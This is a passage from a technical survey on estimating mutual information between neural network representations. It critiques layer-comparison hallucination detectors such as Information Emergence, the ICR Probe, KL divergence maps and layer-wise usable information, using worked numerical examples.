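The largest lower bound on mutual information that can be guaranteed is 27 bits with 1,024 samples and 47 bits with a million. Guaranteeing a lower bound of 850 bits would take about 10¹²⁷ samples.

The proof relies on the fact that a small sample gives little information about rare events. If 1,000 draws from a collection are all different, the collection might contain a hundred million equally likely items, which is an entropy of about 27 bits, or it might contain vastly more. The samples would look the same in both cases, so a method that reliably avoids overestimating entropy in the first case can't report more than about 27 bits in the second. Mutual information between discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either one, so a guaranteed lower bound on it is also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy and has the same limitation. McAllester and Stratos extend the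 result to continuous variables by dividing them into bins.

The theorem doesn't rule out accurate estimates that rest on assumptions. If we know the data are normally distributed, we can estimate the correlations and put them into the formula, which is feasible when there are many more samples than coordinates. McAllester and Stratos suggest training models to estimate two entropies and subtracting one from the other. This can produce large values, but they are neither upper nor lower bounds on the mutual information.

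More recent estimators use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. If knowing Y helps the model remove noise from X, the size of the improvement gives the mutual information. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested one of these estimators, MINDE-C, on normal variables with 64 coordinates each and 100,000 training samples. It recovered about 100 of 128 nats, well above the logarithmic limit of 11.5 nats for that sample size. They then rescaled each coordinate to follow a uniform distribution, which doesn't change the mutual information, and the estimate fell to about 50 nats. The estimate may therefore depend heavily on the shape of the distribution, which we don't know for hidden states.

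Knowing the shape of the distribution doesn't always make the estimate reliable. Two normal variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have a mutual information of 9.5 bits. That correlation differs from a perfect one, where mutual information is infinite, by about the precision of single-precision arithmetic. Foresti and colleagues calculate that a given error in the correlation causes an error in mutual information that grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

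### Sliced mutual information

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by measuring sliced mutual information instead, which Goldfeld and Greenewald proposed in 2021. This method projects X and Y onto random directions, reducing each to a single number, and averages the mutual information between the two numbers over many pairs of directions. Each calculation involves only two coordinates, for which KSG works well. The true average is zero only if X and Y are independent.

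The average can nevertheless be a poor guide to how much information two vectors share. *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) derives the average's exact value for independent normal pairs like those in our example. With 4,096 pairs and a correlation of 0.5, the average is about 0.00004 bits, while the mutual information is 850 bits. A random direction in X and a random direction in Y mostly pick up coordinates that aren't partners, so the two projections are almost independent. Even as the correlation approaches 1 and the mutual information goes to infinity, the average stays below about 0.001 bits.

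Repeating coordinates has the opposite effect. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates in each layer are copies of a single one, and the two originals have a correlation of 0.5. The information the layers share falls to 0.21 bits, but the sliced value rises to the same figure, about 5,000 times what it was before. Semenenko and colleagues conclude that the measure is biased towards redundancy. Hidden states usually have the same length at every layer of a model, so dimension alone wouldn't distort a comparison between layers. But if coordinates within a layer become more correlated in later layers, sliced mutual information could rise even though the layers share no more information.

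### Matrix entropy and its mutual information

Another family of measures starts with the similarities between samples. Take the hidden states of N prompts at one layer, compute the similarity of every pair with a kernel (a function that is large for similar vectors), and put the results in an N × N matrix. Divide the matrix by the sum of its diagonal, so that its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to one and can be treated like probabilities. The matrix-based Rényi entropy is

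S_α = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ λᵢ^α

where the analyst chooses α. As α approaches 1, this becomes −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ, the usual entropy formula applied to the eigenvalues. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, call this version matrix entropy. They use the inner product as the kernel and the tokens of one prompt and response as the samples, in order to test it as a sign of hallucination.

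Matrix entropy measures how spread out the hidden states are. Two identical states have eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and an entropy of zero. Two perpendicular states of equal length have eigenvalues of ½ and ½ and an entropy of one bit. The unit is bits because the formula uses a base-2 logarithm, but the entropy does not measure how much anyone could learn about the prompt from its hidden state.

To get a mutual information between two layers, one computes a similarity matrix for each, A and B, using the same prompts in the same order. Multiplying them entry by entry and rescaling gives a joint matrix, in which two prompts are similar only if they are similar at both layers. The mutual information is then

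I_α = S_α(A) + S_α(B) − S_α(joint)

This method needs no density estimate or training, and it always gives the same answer for the same data. But the answer depends on the width of the kernel, just as binning depends on bin size. A Gaussian kernel has a value of 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. If it is so narrow that each state resembles only itself, all three entropies are log₂ N, and so is the result. For 1,024 prompts that is 10 bits, even if the states from the two layers are paired at random. If the kernel is so wide that all states look alike, the result is zero. Widths in between can reveal shared structure at a certain scale, but the results aren't estimates of ordinary mutual information.

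### HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion also compares two similarity matrices. For n samples, its standard estimate is

HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

K contains the similarities between the x values, and L contains those between the y values. The matrix H subtracts row and column averages, and tr is the sum of the diagonal. The formula multiplies each centred similarity in K by the corresponding one in L and adds up the products. The score is therefore high when samples that are similar in X are also similar in Y. With a Gaussian kernel, the true value is zero only if X and Y are independent.

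The samples must come in pairs, so that the fifth x belongs with the fifth y. Hidden states from two layers meet this requirement because each token has one at both layers. The keywords of a prompt and those of an answer have no natural pairing, and the detector by Chatterjee and colleagues uses an altered formula.

HSIC measures dependence, but not in bits. Suppose X and Y each have one coordinate, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and we use the product of two values as their similarity. The true HSIC is then the squared covariance, 0.25. If we double every x, HSIC rises to 1, while the mutual information remains 0.2075 bits. A Gaussian kernel of fixed width also responds to changes of scale, and its HSIC can never exceed 1 however much information the variables share. HSIC can therefore drop from one layer to the next without any loss of information.

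The table shows what each method could give for the two layers that share 850 bits, using 1,024 samples.

| Method | Possible result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | At most 10 bits | Gives the maximum even for random pairs if every state has its own bin |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 1 | At most 10.8 bits | Assumes constant density around each sample |
| MINE | No fixed ceiling | Extreme variance when true information is high |
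| InfoNCE | At most 10 bits | Can't distinguish between large values |
| Sliced mutual information | About 0.00004 bits, if computed exactly | Favours repeated information |
| Matrix-based mutual information | At most 10 bits | Depends on the kernel's width |
| HSIC | A score that is not in bits | Depends on the kernel and the scale of the data |

### Tests on data with known answers

To test how estimators perform when the true value is low enough to fall within these limits, researchers need data whose mutual information is known. Czyż and colleagues started from normal and Student distributions with known mutual information and stretched, bent or twisted the variables in reversible ways, which leaves mutual information unchanged. This gave them 40 tasks, most with a true value of no more than 2 nats.

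Neural estimators and KSG did best on most of the test distributions, but neural estimators did much better than KSG when only a few coordinates mattered. All the methods struggled with Student distributions, in which extreme values are common. Reversible transformations of the data also changed the estimates, even though they left the true mutual information unchanged. In a test with three coordinates per variable, neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats for normal data, but only about 2 nats after a spiral twist. Estimates could change between transformer layers in the same way, since each layer rearranges the hidden states.

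Song and Ermon checked estimators for self-consistency, which doesn't require knowing the true mutual information. An estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise when the data is processed, and should double for two independent copies of the same pair. No estimator they tried passed all three tests on images. Methods that model the distributions failed the first two when mutual information was low, and methods that use a critic failed the third when it was high.

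One remedy is to compress the data first. In *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024) train a network to produce short summaries of both variables, then apply a nearest-neighbour-style estimator that needs no model of the distribution. This worked for variables with more than 1,000 coordinates if their dependence had a simple underlying structure. They also applied the method to the internal representations of protein language models, which are similar in kind to the hidden states of a text model, and found information about which proteins interact. However, the true mutual information was not known for the protein models, so those estimates could not be checked against it.

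*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) tests how simple the structure has to be, using pairs of 500-coordinate variables that share 4 bits. When the shared bits came from ten underlying dimensions, neural estimators found nearly the right value from only 256 samples. When the bits were spread over 100 dimensions, the estimators recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 underlying dimensions, the estimates were still far too low. In our 850-bit example, all 4,096 dimensions contribute a little, which is the hardest arrangement for these methods.

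More data can also make an estimate worse. When Abdelaleem and colleagues raised the true value to 8 bits, SMILE, a version of MINE in which Song and Ermon limit extreme scores, greatly overestimated it as the sample grew. A variant that kept the learned summaries from becoming too specific to the samples stayed close to 8 bits. InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits because it compared 128 samples at a time.

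In 2026, Foresti and colleagues found that no estimator was best in every case. In one test, they took images from ten classes, had a network reduce each one to 16 numbers, and paired images from the same class. The true mutual information was at most 2.3 nats. KSG was off by no more than 0.01 nats and InfoNCE by no more than 0.03, but WKL, another method based on nearest neighbours, was off by the full true value every time. With 512 numbers per image, KSG didn't finish within the time limit, while InfoNCE and MINE were still accurate to within 0.05 nats. In a different test, on raw digit images that shared 5 nats of information through their brightness, MINE was off by 2.3 nats.

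Estimators can therefore handle hundreds of coordinates if the shared information is limited and easy to extract. An answer is either correct or incorrect, so a hidden state can contain at most one bit about its correctness, which is within the range where these methods can work. The information shared by two layers has no comparable limit.

### Checks for an estimate on hidden states

A published estimate of mutual information between layers is hard to interpret without at least these checks:

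1. Run the estimator on synthetic data with the same number of coordinates and samples and a known answer. One can also build such data from real hidden states, much as Foresti and colleagues did with images. Take prompts from 16 equally common topics, and pair a random state at one layer with a random state at the other from a different prompt on the same topic. If the topic is perfectly recognizable from either state, and the states share nothing else, the answer is 4 bits.

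2. Shuffle the pairs, so that each state at one layer goes with a state from an unrelated prompt at the other. The true value is now zero, and any estimate clearly above it is bias. A method can pass this test and still be wrong about strong dependence, as InfoNCE shows.

3. Repeat the measurement on a model with the same architecture and random weights. If the estimate is just as high, it doesn't show anything that the model learned in training. If it differs, the cause may still be the scale or arrangement of the vectors, so the analyst should standardize both models' states in the same way.

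4. Vary the number of samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues divide the data into one, two, three and up to ten equal parts and estimate the mutual information in each part. If the averages lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the number of parts, they extend the line to estimate the value for unlimited data. If not, they report that the estimate failed. For InfoNCE, one should also increase the number of candidates, because an estimate that keeps rising with log₂ K mostly reflects K. Comparisons between sound and hallucinated answers need equal numbers of both.

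5. Use several estimators that fail in different ways, such as KSG on compressed states, InfoNCE and SMILE. Agreement is weak evidence if all of them are near their ceilings, but a large disagreement is a good reason not to trust any of them. In the 8-bit test by Abdelaleem and colleagues, the gap between InfoNCE and SMILE would have revealed the problem even to someone who didn't know the true value.

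## What do comparisons of one layer with another reveal about hallucination?

Few studies estimate mutual information between successive layers of a language model. The most direct attempt is Chen and colleagues' Information Emergence score, designed to measure how much meaning a model draws from a sequence beyond what it draws from the separate tokens. They examined hallucination only as a side question, in a small experiment.

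### Information Emergence

The score is the sequence-level mutual information minus the average token-level mutual information. For "large language model", the experimenter runs the model on all three tokens and estimates the mutual information between the last token's hidden states at two successive layers. The experimenter then runs the model on each word alone and makes the same estimate for each.

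Chen and colleagues made each estimate with a version of MINE. They trained the critic, a ten-layer network, on about 300,000 sequences of equal length and kept the highest value it reached during training. They also evaluated the critic on the same sequences, so memorization could push the estimate above the true value.

We can check whether it did with one of their datasets, which consists of lists of four countries, such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia," drawn from 25 names without repeats. The dataset contains each of the 303,600 possible lists once. The mutual information between two layers can't exceed the entropy of the lists, which is the base-2 logarithm of 303,600. The published scores for these lists seem to be the sequence-level mutual information with nothing subtracted, so we can compare them directly with that limit.

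| Countries read so far | Possible lists | Highest possible value (bits) | Estimate, GPT2-XL | Estimate, OpenLlama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 600 | 9.23 | 9.46 | 9.47 |
| 3 | 13,800 | 13.75 | 15.32 | 15.29 |
| 4 | 303,600 | 18.21 | 28.44 | 52.28 |

For one or two countries, both models score almost exactly what the number of lists predicts. This is the "ten bits for any model" problem in real data. At four countries, the estimates are impossible because they exceed the limit set by the number of lists. (The unit is unclear in the paper; if it is nats, the limit is only 12.6.) Chen and colleagues report that larger models score higher, but only once the list is long enough. At those lengths the estimates have passed the limit, so the difference between models is probably estimation error.

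The counting argument also explains their finding that the score rises with each new country but not with the comma after it, because the comma is the same in every list and adds no uncertainty. With ordinary sentences, GPT2-XL's estimates levelled off at around 18, close to the base-2 logarithm of 300,000 sentences, which is 18.2. Depth made almost no difference for short lists. With two animals, the estimate was between 6.88 and 6.90 for every pair of successive layers. The argument fits less well with the estimate for a single animal, which was 2.83 when the exact value should be 4 bits, and with Gemma's estimates for ordinary sentences, which went well past 18. Chen and colleagues describe GPT2-XL as having 12 layers, when it has 48, so it isn't clear which hidden states they used.

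One test by Chen and colleagues suggests that their estimates respond to something besides the number of sequences. They shuffled the words of their sentences, which leaves about as many distinct sequences as before, so the exact mutual information should have stayed about the same. But the estimate for the seventh token fell from 17.3 to 11.6, apparently because the critic was worse at matching the hidden states of scrambled text. The drop reflects what a limited observer can do with those states.

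To study hallucination, Chen and colleagues had GPT2-XL continue lists of different lengths and counted a continuation as correct if it belonged to the category and wasn't a repeat. With four countries in the prompt, 88% of continuations were correct. With six, only 22% were, and the model often got stuck repeating items such as "United States of America". The score rose from 27 with four countries to 82 with six, and its standard deviation rose from 2.6 to 7.2. The highest possible value for six countries is 26.9 bits. Chen and colleagues conclude that a high, unstable score accompanies certain hallucinations.

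Even at face value, the numbers give only mixed support to the idea that information flows weakly when a model hallucinates. The score and the accuracy rose together up to four countries, but from four to six the score tripled while accuracy fell sharply. The comparison also covers only seven prompt lengths, and anything else that changes with length would show the same correlation. When the lists contained only Asian countries, accuracy rose with length instead, reaching 85% at six. Repeating a country is also an odd kind of hallucination, because it isn't a false claim about the world. Chen and colleagues didn't score individual answers or report an AUROC, so their experiment doesn't test whether the score can detect hallucinations.

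### Information peaks and the correct answer

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states with the correct answer instead of with another layer. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, on 100 competition mathematics problems. They took the last layer's hidden state for each token the model generated, then fed the model the correct answer separately and took the hidden state for that. They measured the dependence between the two with HSIC as a stand-in for mutual information.

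The value was low and steady for most tokens, with occasional spikes. Qian and colleagues call a token a peak if its value exceeds the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, a common rule for outliers. Peaks made up 0.5% to 5% of tokens, depending on the model, and were often words like "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". The models that the reasoning models were trained from had lower values on average and less pronounced peaks.

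The measurement has problems. HSIC needs paired samples, and the paper doesn't explain what the samples are when it plots a curve for a single problem. HSIC also can't exceed 1 with the Gaussian kernel and formula that Qian and colleagues give, but their averages for several models are above 3. The code may rescale the values, and if it does, comparisons between models depend on the rescaling method.

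They support the link between information and accuracy with a theorem. If H(y) is the entropy of the correct answer and I is the information that all the hidden states together have about it, the probability of error is at most

½ [H(y) − I]

with both terms in bits. If there are 16 equally likely answers and the hidden states provide 3 of the 4 bits, the error rate is at most 50%. The proof, however, replaces the model's answer with the best guess that anyone could make from the hidden states. A mathematics problem determines its answer, and the hidden states almost always determine the problem, so I equals H(y) and the bound is zero. Applied to the model itself, the theorem would imply that it never makes a mistake, even if its weights are random.

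The experiments on the words are more convincing. When Qian and colleagues stopped a model from generating the words found at peaks, its accuracy on mathematics problems dropped considerably, while blocking the same number of other tokens made little difference. However, they don't mention matching the two groups for frequency, and words like "So" and "Let" are common in this kind of text.

None of this can flag a wrong answer, because computing the peaks requires the correct answer. Qian and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by running the hidden states at peaks through a layer a second time. Since they couldn't find peaks without the answers, they listed words that often appeared at peaks in training problems and repeated the layer whenever the model wrote one of them. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) has the same limitation, since it estimates matrix-based mutual information between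 each layer's states and the target labels.

No published study appears to have tested estimated mutual information between layers as a hallucination detector. Kim and colleagues come closest, but they measure usable information rather than mutual information. Detectors that compare layers use quantities computable for a single answer, mostly divergences.

### When the later layer is right

The Jensen–Shannon contrast of Chuang and colleagues was an early comparison of this kind, though they used it to choose better tokens. ReDeEP, a 2024 method, builds on such a contrast to detect hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe ReDeEP as examining how specific layers use the external text and the knowledge stored in the model's weights.

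It is tempting to read a large divergence as a sign of trouble. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State, and we consider only three possible next tokens. These are made-up logit-lens readings at two layers:

| | Seattle | Olympia | Spokane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 30 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from layer 30 to layer 16 is

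0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.1) = 2.4 − 0.3 + 0 = 2.1 bits

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.45 bits. Both values are large for three outcomes because the later layers have retrieved the right answer. If the model had failed to retrieve it and stayed with "Seattle" at layer 30, the divergence would be zero and the answer would be wrong.

Now suppose the question is which of the three cities is the largest, and the readings are the same. The divergence is still 2.1 bits, but the model has now moved from the right answer to a wrong one, so no threshold on the divergence can separate the two cases.

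The 2.1 bits aren't mutual information either. If every prompt in a set produced exactly these two readings, we would know layer 30's reading without looking at layer 16, so the mutual information between the readings would be zero. In another set, the two layers' readings might match on every prompt, with each of the three cities the favourite equally often. The divergence would then be zero, but we could predict the favourite at layer 30 from the favourite at layer 16, and the mutual information between the favourites would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

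*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) takes the difference between the next-token probabilities of adjacent layers and computes the cosine similarity between successive differences. A strongly negative value means that a layer has reversed the previous change, and the method labels it a hallucinated layer. In the example about the capital, suppose three adjacent layers give probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The changes are (+0.4, −0.2, −0.2) and (−0.7, +0.7, 0), with a cosine similarity of −0.87. Unless the threshold is lower than that, the method would label the third layer hallucinated, even though that layer made the correct answer, "Olympia", the most probable.

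In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) instead treat a large late change as a sign of confidence. They first measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each layer's logit-lens reading and the final output. It generally fell with depth, but the curves for individual tokens were highly irregular. They then switched to the cosine similarity between each layer's hidden state and the last one, and found that uncertain answers fluctuated more in the early layers and converged more slowly.

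Their score has two parts. They find the layer where the similarity curve bends most sharply, and measure how stable the similarity was before that layer and how steeply it rose afterwards. The steepness is an average of the steps from the bend to the last layer. All the intermediate values cancel, and the last layer's similarity to itself is 1, so the average is simply

(1 − s) / (L − τ)

where τ is the layer of the bend, s is the similarity there and L is the number of layers. In a 32-layer model with a bend at layer 20, a similarity of 0.4 gives 0.05 and a similarity of 0.88 gives 0.01. The hidden state that still had further to go gets the higher confidence.

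With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.84 on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine questions. On grade-school mathematics it reached 0.71, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and checks whether they mean the same thing. Bu and colleagues didn't compare it with a trained probe. *D2HScore* (2025) describes another detector that needs no training. It combines the spread of hidden states within each layer with the drift of important tokens' states from layer to layer. It outperformed earlier training-free methods on five benchmarks.

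### Maps of divergence between all layers

Badash and colleagues train a classifier to learn which divergences go with errors. Its input is the grid described earlier, a square map of Kullback–Leibler divergences between the softmaxed hidden states of all pairs of layers. For classification tasks, they compute the map at the predicted option, and for open questions, at the last token or the tokens that contain the exact answer. Before applying softmax, they divide the coordinates of the hidden states by a temperature that controls how peaked the result is. They can also compress the divergences into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and outputs a probability that the answer is correct.

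Badash and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B, with datasets that included trivia, film questions, mathematics, movie reviews and pronoun puzzles. The main baseline was a linear probe on the hidden states. They evaluated the methods with AUPRC and the Brier loss. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well ranking answers by score separates errors from correct answers. Its value for random guessing depends on how common the target class is, which is not true of AUROC. The Brier loss is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that an answer is correct and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). They report one minus this loss, so higher is better for both measures.

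The table shows the average difference between the maps and the probe in percentage points. Positive numbers favour the maps.

| Model | AUPRC, same dataset | AUPRC, new dataset | Brier, same dataset | Brier, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 | +4.88 | +21.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 | +1.52 | +4.35 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 | +3.38 | +4.28 |

The probe ranked answers slightly better when training and test questions came from the same dataset, while the maps did slightly better on datasets they hadn't trained on. This is a respectable result for 1,024 numbers, given that a single hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. But the maps draw on every layer and the probe on only one, so the comparison doesn't show whether divergences are a good way to combine layers. Testing that would require giving a classifier the same layers with and without the differences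 between them, as an ablation in *PARALLAX* (2026) does.

The largest gains are in the Brier score, and they are hard to interpret. A detector can rank answers well and still give poor probabilities. A simple recalibration can often fix this, but Badash and colleagues didn't recalibrate either method. They give actual scores for one experiment, in which they trained the detectors on Qwen3-14B at full precision and tested them on a version with weights rounded to 4 bits. The maps averaged 0.37 and the probe 0.32. On this scale, where higher is better, a detector that always answers "50%" scores 0.75, so both methods did worse than that. If the numbers are instead losses, where lower is better, the probe did better than the maps.

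The maps had mixed results against ACT-ViT, a more elaborate detector that treats the hidden states of all layers and tokens as a kind of image and classifies it. With Mistral-7B, the maps had an AUPRC of 73% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, against 54% for ACT-ViT. On TriviaQA, the maps had 55% against 83% for ACT-ViT. The maps rose to 71% on TriviaQA when their classifier was trained on movie reviews instead of TriviaQA itself. Training on TriviaQA should have worked better, so a gap this large suggests that individual results are noisy.

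### Coordinates are not outcomes

When softmax turns logits into probabilities, the outcomes are tokens, and the model picks exactly one of them. The coordinates of a hidden state are all used at once, so a "probability" of 0.02 for a coordinate isn't the chance of anything. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is normally the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes from one distribution with a code designed for another, but coordinates provide no outcomes to record, so the unit loses its meaning too.

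The numbers also depend on features of the vectors that may not affect what the model computes. Suppose a hidden state with three coordinates is (1, 0, 0) at one layer and (3, 0, 0) at a later one. Softmax gives (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) and (0.91, 0.05, 0.05), and the divergence from the first to the second is 0.56 bits. But the model normalizes a vector's length before the output projection, so the logit lens would predict the same token with the same probability at both layers. Because hidden states tend to get longer with depth, every map probably reflects this growth in part.

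Softmax also treats positive and negative coordinates unequally. A coordinate of −5 can affect the next layer as much as one of +5, but it gets about 22,000 times less weight. The divergence depends on the choice of axes too, as one would expect from Elhage and colleagues' point about rotation. The states (1, 1) and (2, 2) both become (0.5, 0.5), so their divergence is zero. Rotating both by 45 degrees, so that they lie along the first axis, raises it to 0.17 bits. Neither rescaling nor rotation would change the mutual information between two layers.

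The maps can still be useful to a classifier, because a trained model's axes and typical vector lengths are fixed. The classifier only needs the numbers to differ consistently between right and wrong answers. The formula doesn't seem to matter much. When Badash and colleagues replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, most results changed by less than one percentage point.

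Interpreting the maps as information flow is riskier. For Mistral-7B, the classifier relied mostly on pairs of nearby layers, while for Qwen3-14B, distant pairs also mattered. Badash and colleagues suggest that Qwen integrates relevant information over a wider range of layers. But the difference might also arise because the two models' vectors grow at different rates, and we can't tell from the maps which explanation is right.

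### The ICR Probe

Zhang and colleagues look at what each layer adds to a hidden state. They ask whether the attention part or the feed-forward part of this update dominates, and they associate the feed-forward part with knowledge stored in the weights. The feed-forward part takes the attention part as input and may only be reinforcing it, so comparing the sizes of the two parts wouldn't show which one dominates.

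Their ICR (Information Contribution to Residual Stream) score is an indirect measure. For one token at one layer, they compute two distributions over the tokens in the text. The first is the attention weights, averaged over the layer's heads. For the second, they measure how far the layer's update points in the direction of each token's hidden state, then apply softmax. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, restricted to the 20 tokens with the most attention.

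Suppose there are only two tokens, with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the update's distribution is also 0.9 and 0.1, the score is zero, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention drove the update. If it is 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.53 bits, and they attribute the update to the feed-forward part. But attention alone can also produce a high score, because an attention head multiplies the other tokens' hidden states by learned matrices before adding them, which can turn them in a completely different direction.

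Their detector averages the scores over the tokens at each layer and passes the resulting list, one number per layer, to a small neural network trained on labeled answers. They used 10,000 examples from each of four datasets, 80% of them for training. The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the hidden states of specific layers.

| Model | Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
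|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | ICR Probe | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ICR Probe | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | ICR Probe | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The ICR Probe won ten of the twelve comparisons, using a few dozen numbers per answer while SAPLMA used thousands. A single layer's score was informative even without a trained network. On HaluEval, a benchmark for hallucination detection, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.77. But choosing that layer requires labelled answers, and the best layer differs between models. It was layer 10 for Llama-3 and layer 21 for Gemma-2.

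An ablation casts doubt on the explanation for these results. Zhang and colleagues replaced Gemma-2's attention weights with a uniform distribution. The score then no longer compared the update with attention and only measured how evenly the update was spread over the tokens. Its AUROC was still 0.77 to 0.80 on the four datasets, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the full score. Most of the signal therefore doesn't depend on whether attention or the feed-forward part dominates.

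In another test, they removed a third of the layers at a time. Removing the middle third lowered the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.80 to 0.72, the largest drop on that dataset. On HaluEval, removing the last third lowered performance more than removing the middle third. They also tried the detector on single tokens. It gave key words in wrong answers a low probability of being correct, such as 0.19 for "Vietnam". But a blank space in the same answer scored 0.03, and one in a correct answer scored 0.06, so a low score for a single token isn't a reliable sign of an error.

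The probe transferred fairly well to new datasets with Gemma-2, where the AUROC never fell below 0.66. It did worse with Llama-3, where a probe trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on TriviaQA, and one trained on HotpotQA had 0.59. These two results contradict Zhang and colleagues' statement that all the values exceed 0.6.

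## Can usable information, summed over layers, reveal questions the model cannot answer?

Kim and colleagues, who presented their final version at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, use a different method from the divergence maps and the ICR Probe. They add up, over all layers, how much a supporting passage helps the model predict the question's words, and treat a low total as a sign that the passage doesn't contain the answer. This score needs no training on labelled answers.

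### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define usable information through a guessing game. A player assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y and pays a penalty, the surprise, equal to −log₂ of the probability given to the value that occurs. A probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. The player may use only predictors from a fixed family V, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) the lowest when it sees nothing. Usable information is the difference:

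I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, Xu and colleagues add a condition called optional ignorance, which requires that for any prediction a member of V can make, V also contains a predictor that makes that same prediction for every input. The player can then always ignore X, so seeing X can't make the best average surprise worse, and usable information is never negative.

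Suppose X is a pair of fair coin flips and Y is whether they match. The flips determine Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a logistic regression, which can only add up weighted inputs, does no better than 50/50 on this task, so its usable information is zero. If a processing step then computes a third number, 1 if the flips match and 0 if they don't, logistic regression can predict Y from that number, and usable information rises to 1 bit.

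The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the step, so the gain in usable information does not violate the data processing inequality, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out. But Xu and colleagues call such gains a violation, as do Kim and colleagues.

Usable information is also easier to estimate. For a sufficiently simple family whose predictors never assign extremely low probabilities, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. But *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on the direction of prediction, so I_V(X→Y) and I_V(Y→X) generally differ. One-way functions in cryptography are an extreme case because they are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

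### A value for each example

In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) introduced pointwise usable information. They fine-tune one copy of a model to predict labels from inputs, and another to predict labels from an empty input, which teaches it only how common each label is. Pointwise usable information is log₂ p(y|x) − log₂ p(y), where y is the correct label for input x, the first copy supplies p(y|x) and the second supplies p(y). If two labels are equally common and the first copy gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the value is 0.85 bits. If that probability is 0.1, the value is −2.32 bits. The value for a single example can be negative, for instance when someone has mislabelled it, but the average under the best predictors can't be.

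These values track accuracy well. For BERT-base, a small language model, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that they averaged 3.03 bits higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the gap was 2.45 bits. Predictions began to go wrong at about 0.5 bits on all three datasets they tested.

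This success depends on y being the correct label. A model that gives the correct label a high probability will usually predict it, so a link with accuracy is almost built in. Computing the value also requires knowing the correct label. Kim and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the question as y instead of the answer, but this removes the built-in link with accuracy.

### How the layer-wise score works

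The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the passage followed by the question, and then on the question alone.
2. At every layer, use the logit lens to find the probability of each question token given the tokens before it, and convert it to surprise.
3. Subtract the surprise with the passage from the surprise without it, and average over the question's tokens.
4. Add up the results for all layers.

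For a question token qₜ and a passage c, the contribution is

Σ over layers ℓ of [log₂ p_ℓ(qₜ | earlier question tokens, c) − log₂ p_ℓ(qₜ | earlier question tokens)]

(One line of the paper's derivation has the opposite sign, but its algorithm uses this one.) Here is a made-up example with a three-layer model and one question token:

| Layer | Probability without passage | Surprise (bits) | Probability with passage | Surprise (bits) | Gain (bits) |
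|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/65,536 | 16 | 1/262,144 | 18 | −2 |
| 2 | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/512 | 9 | +1 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 | +3 |
| Sum | | | | | +2 |

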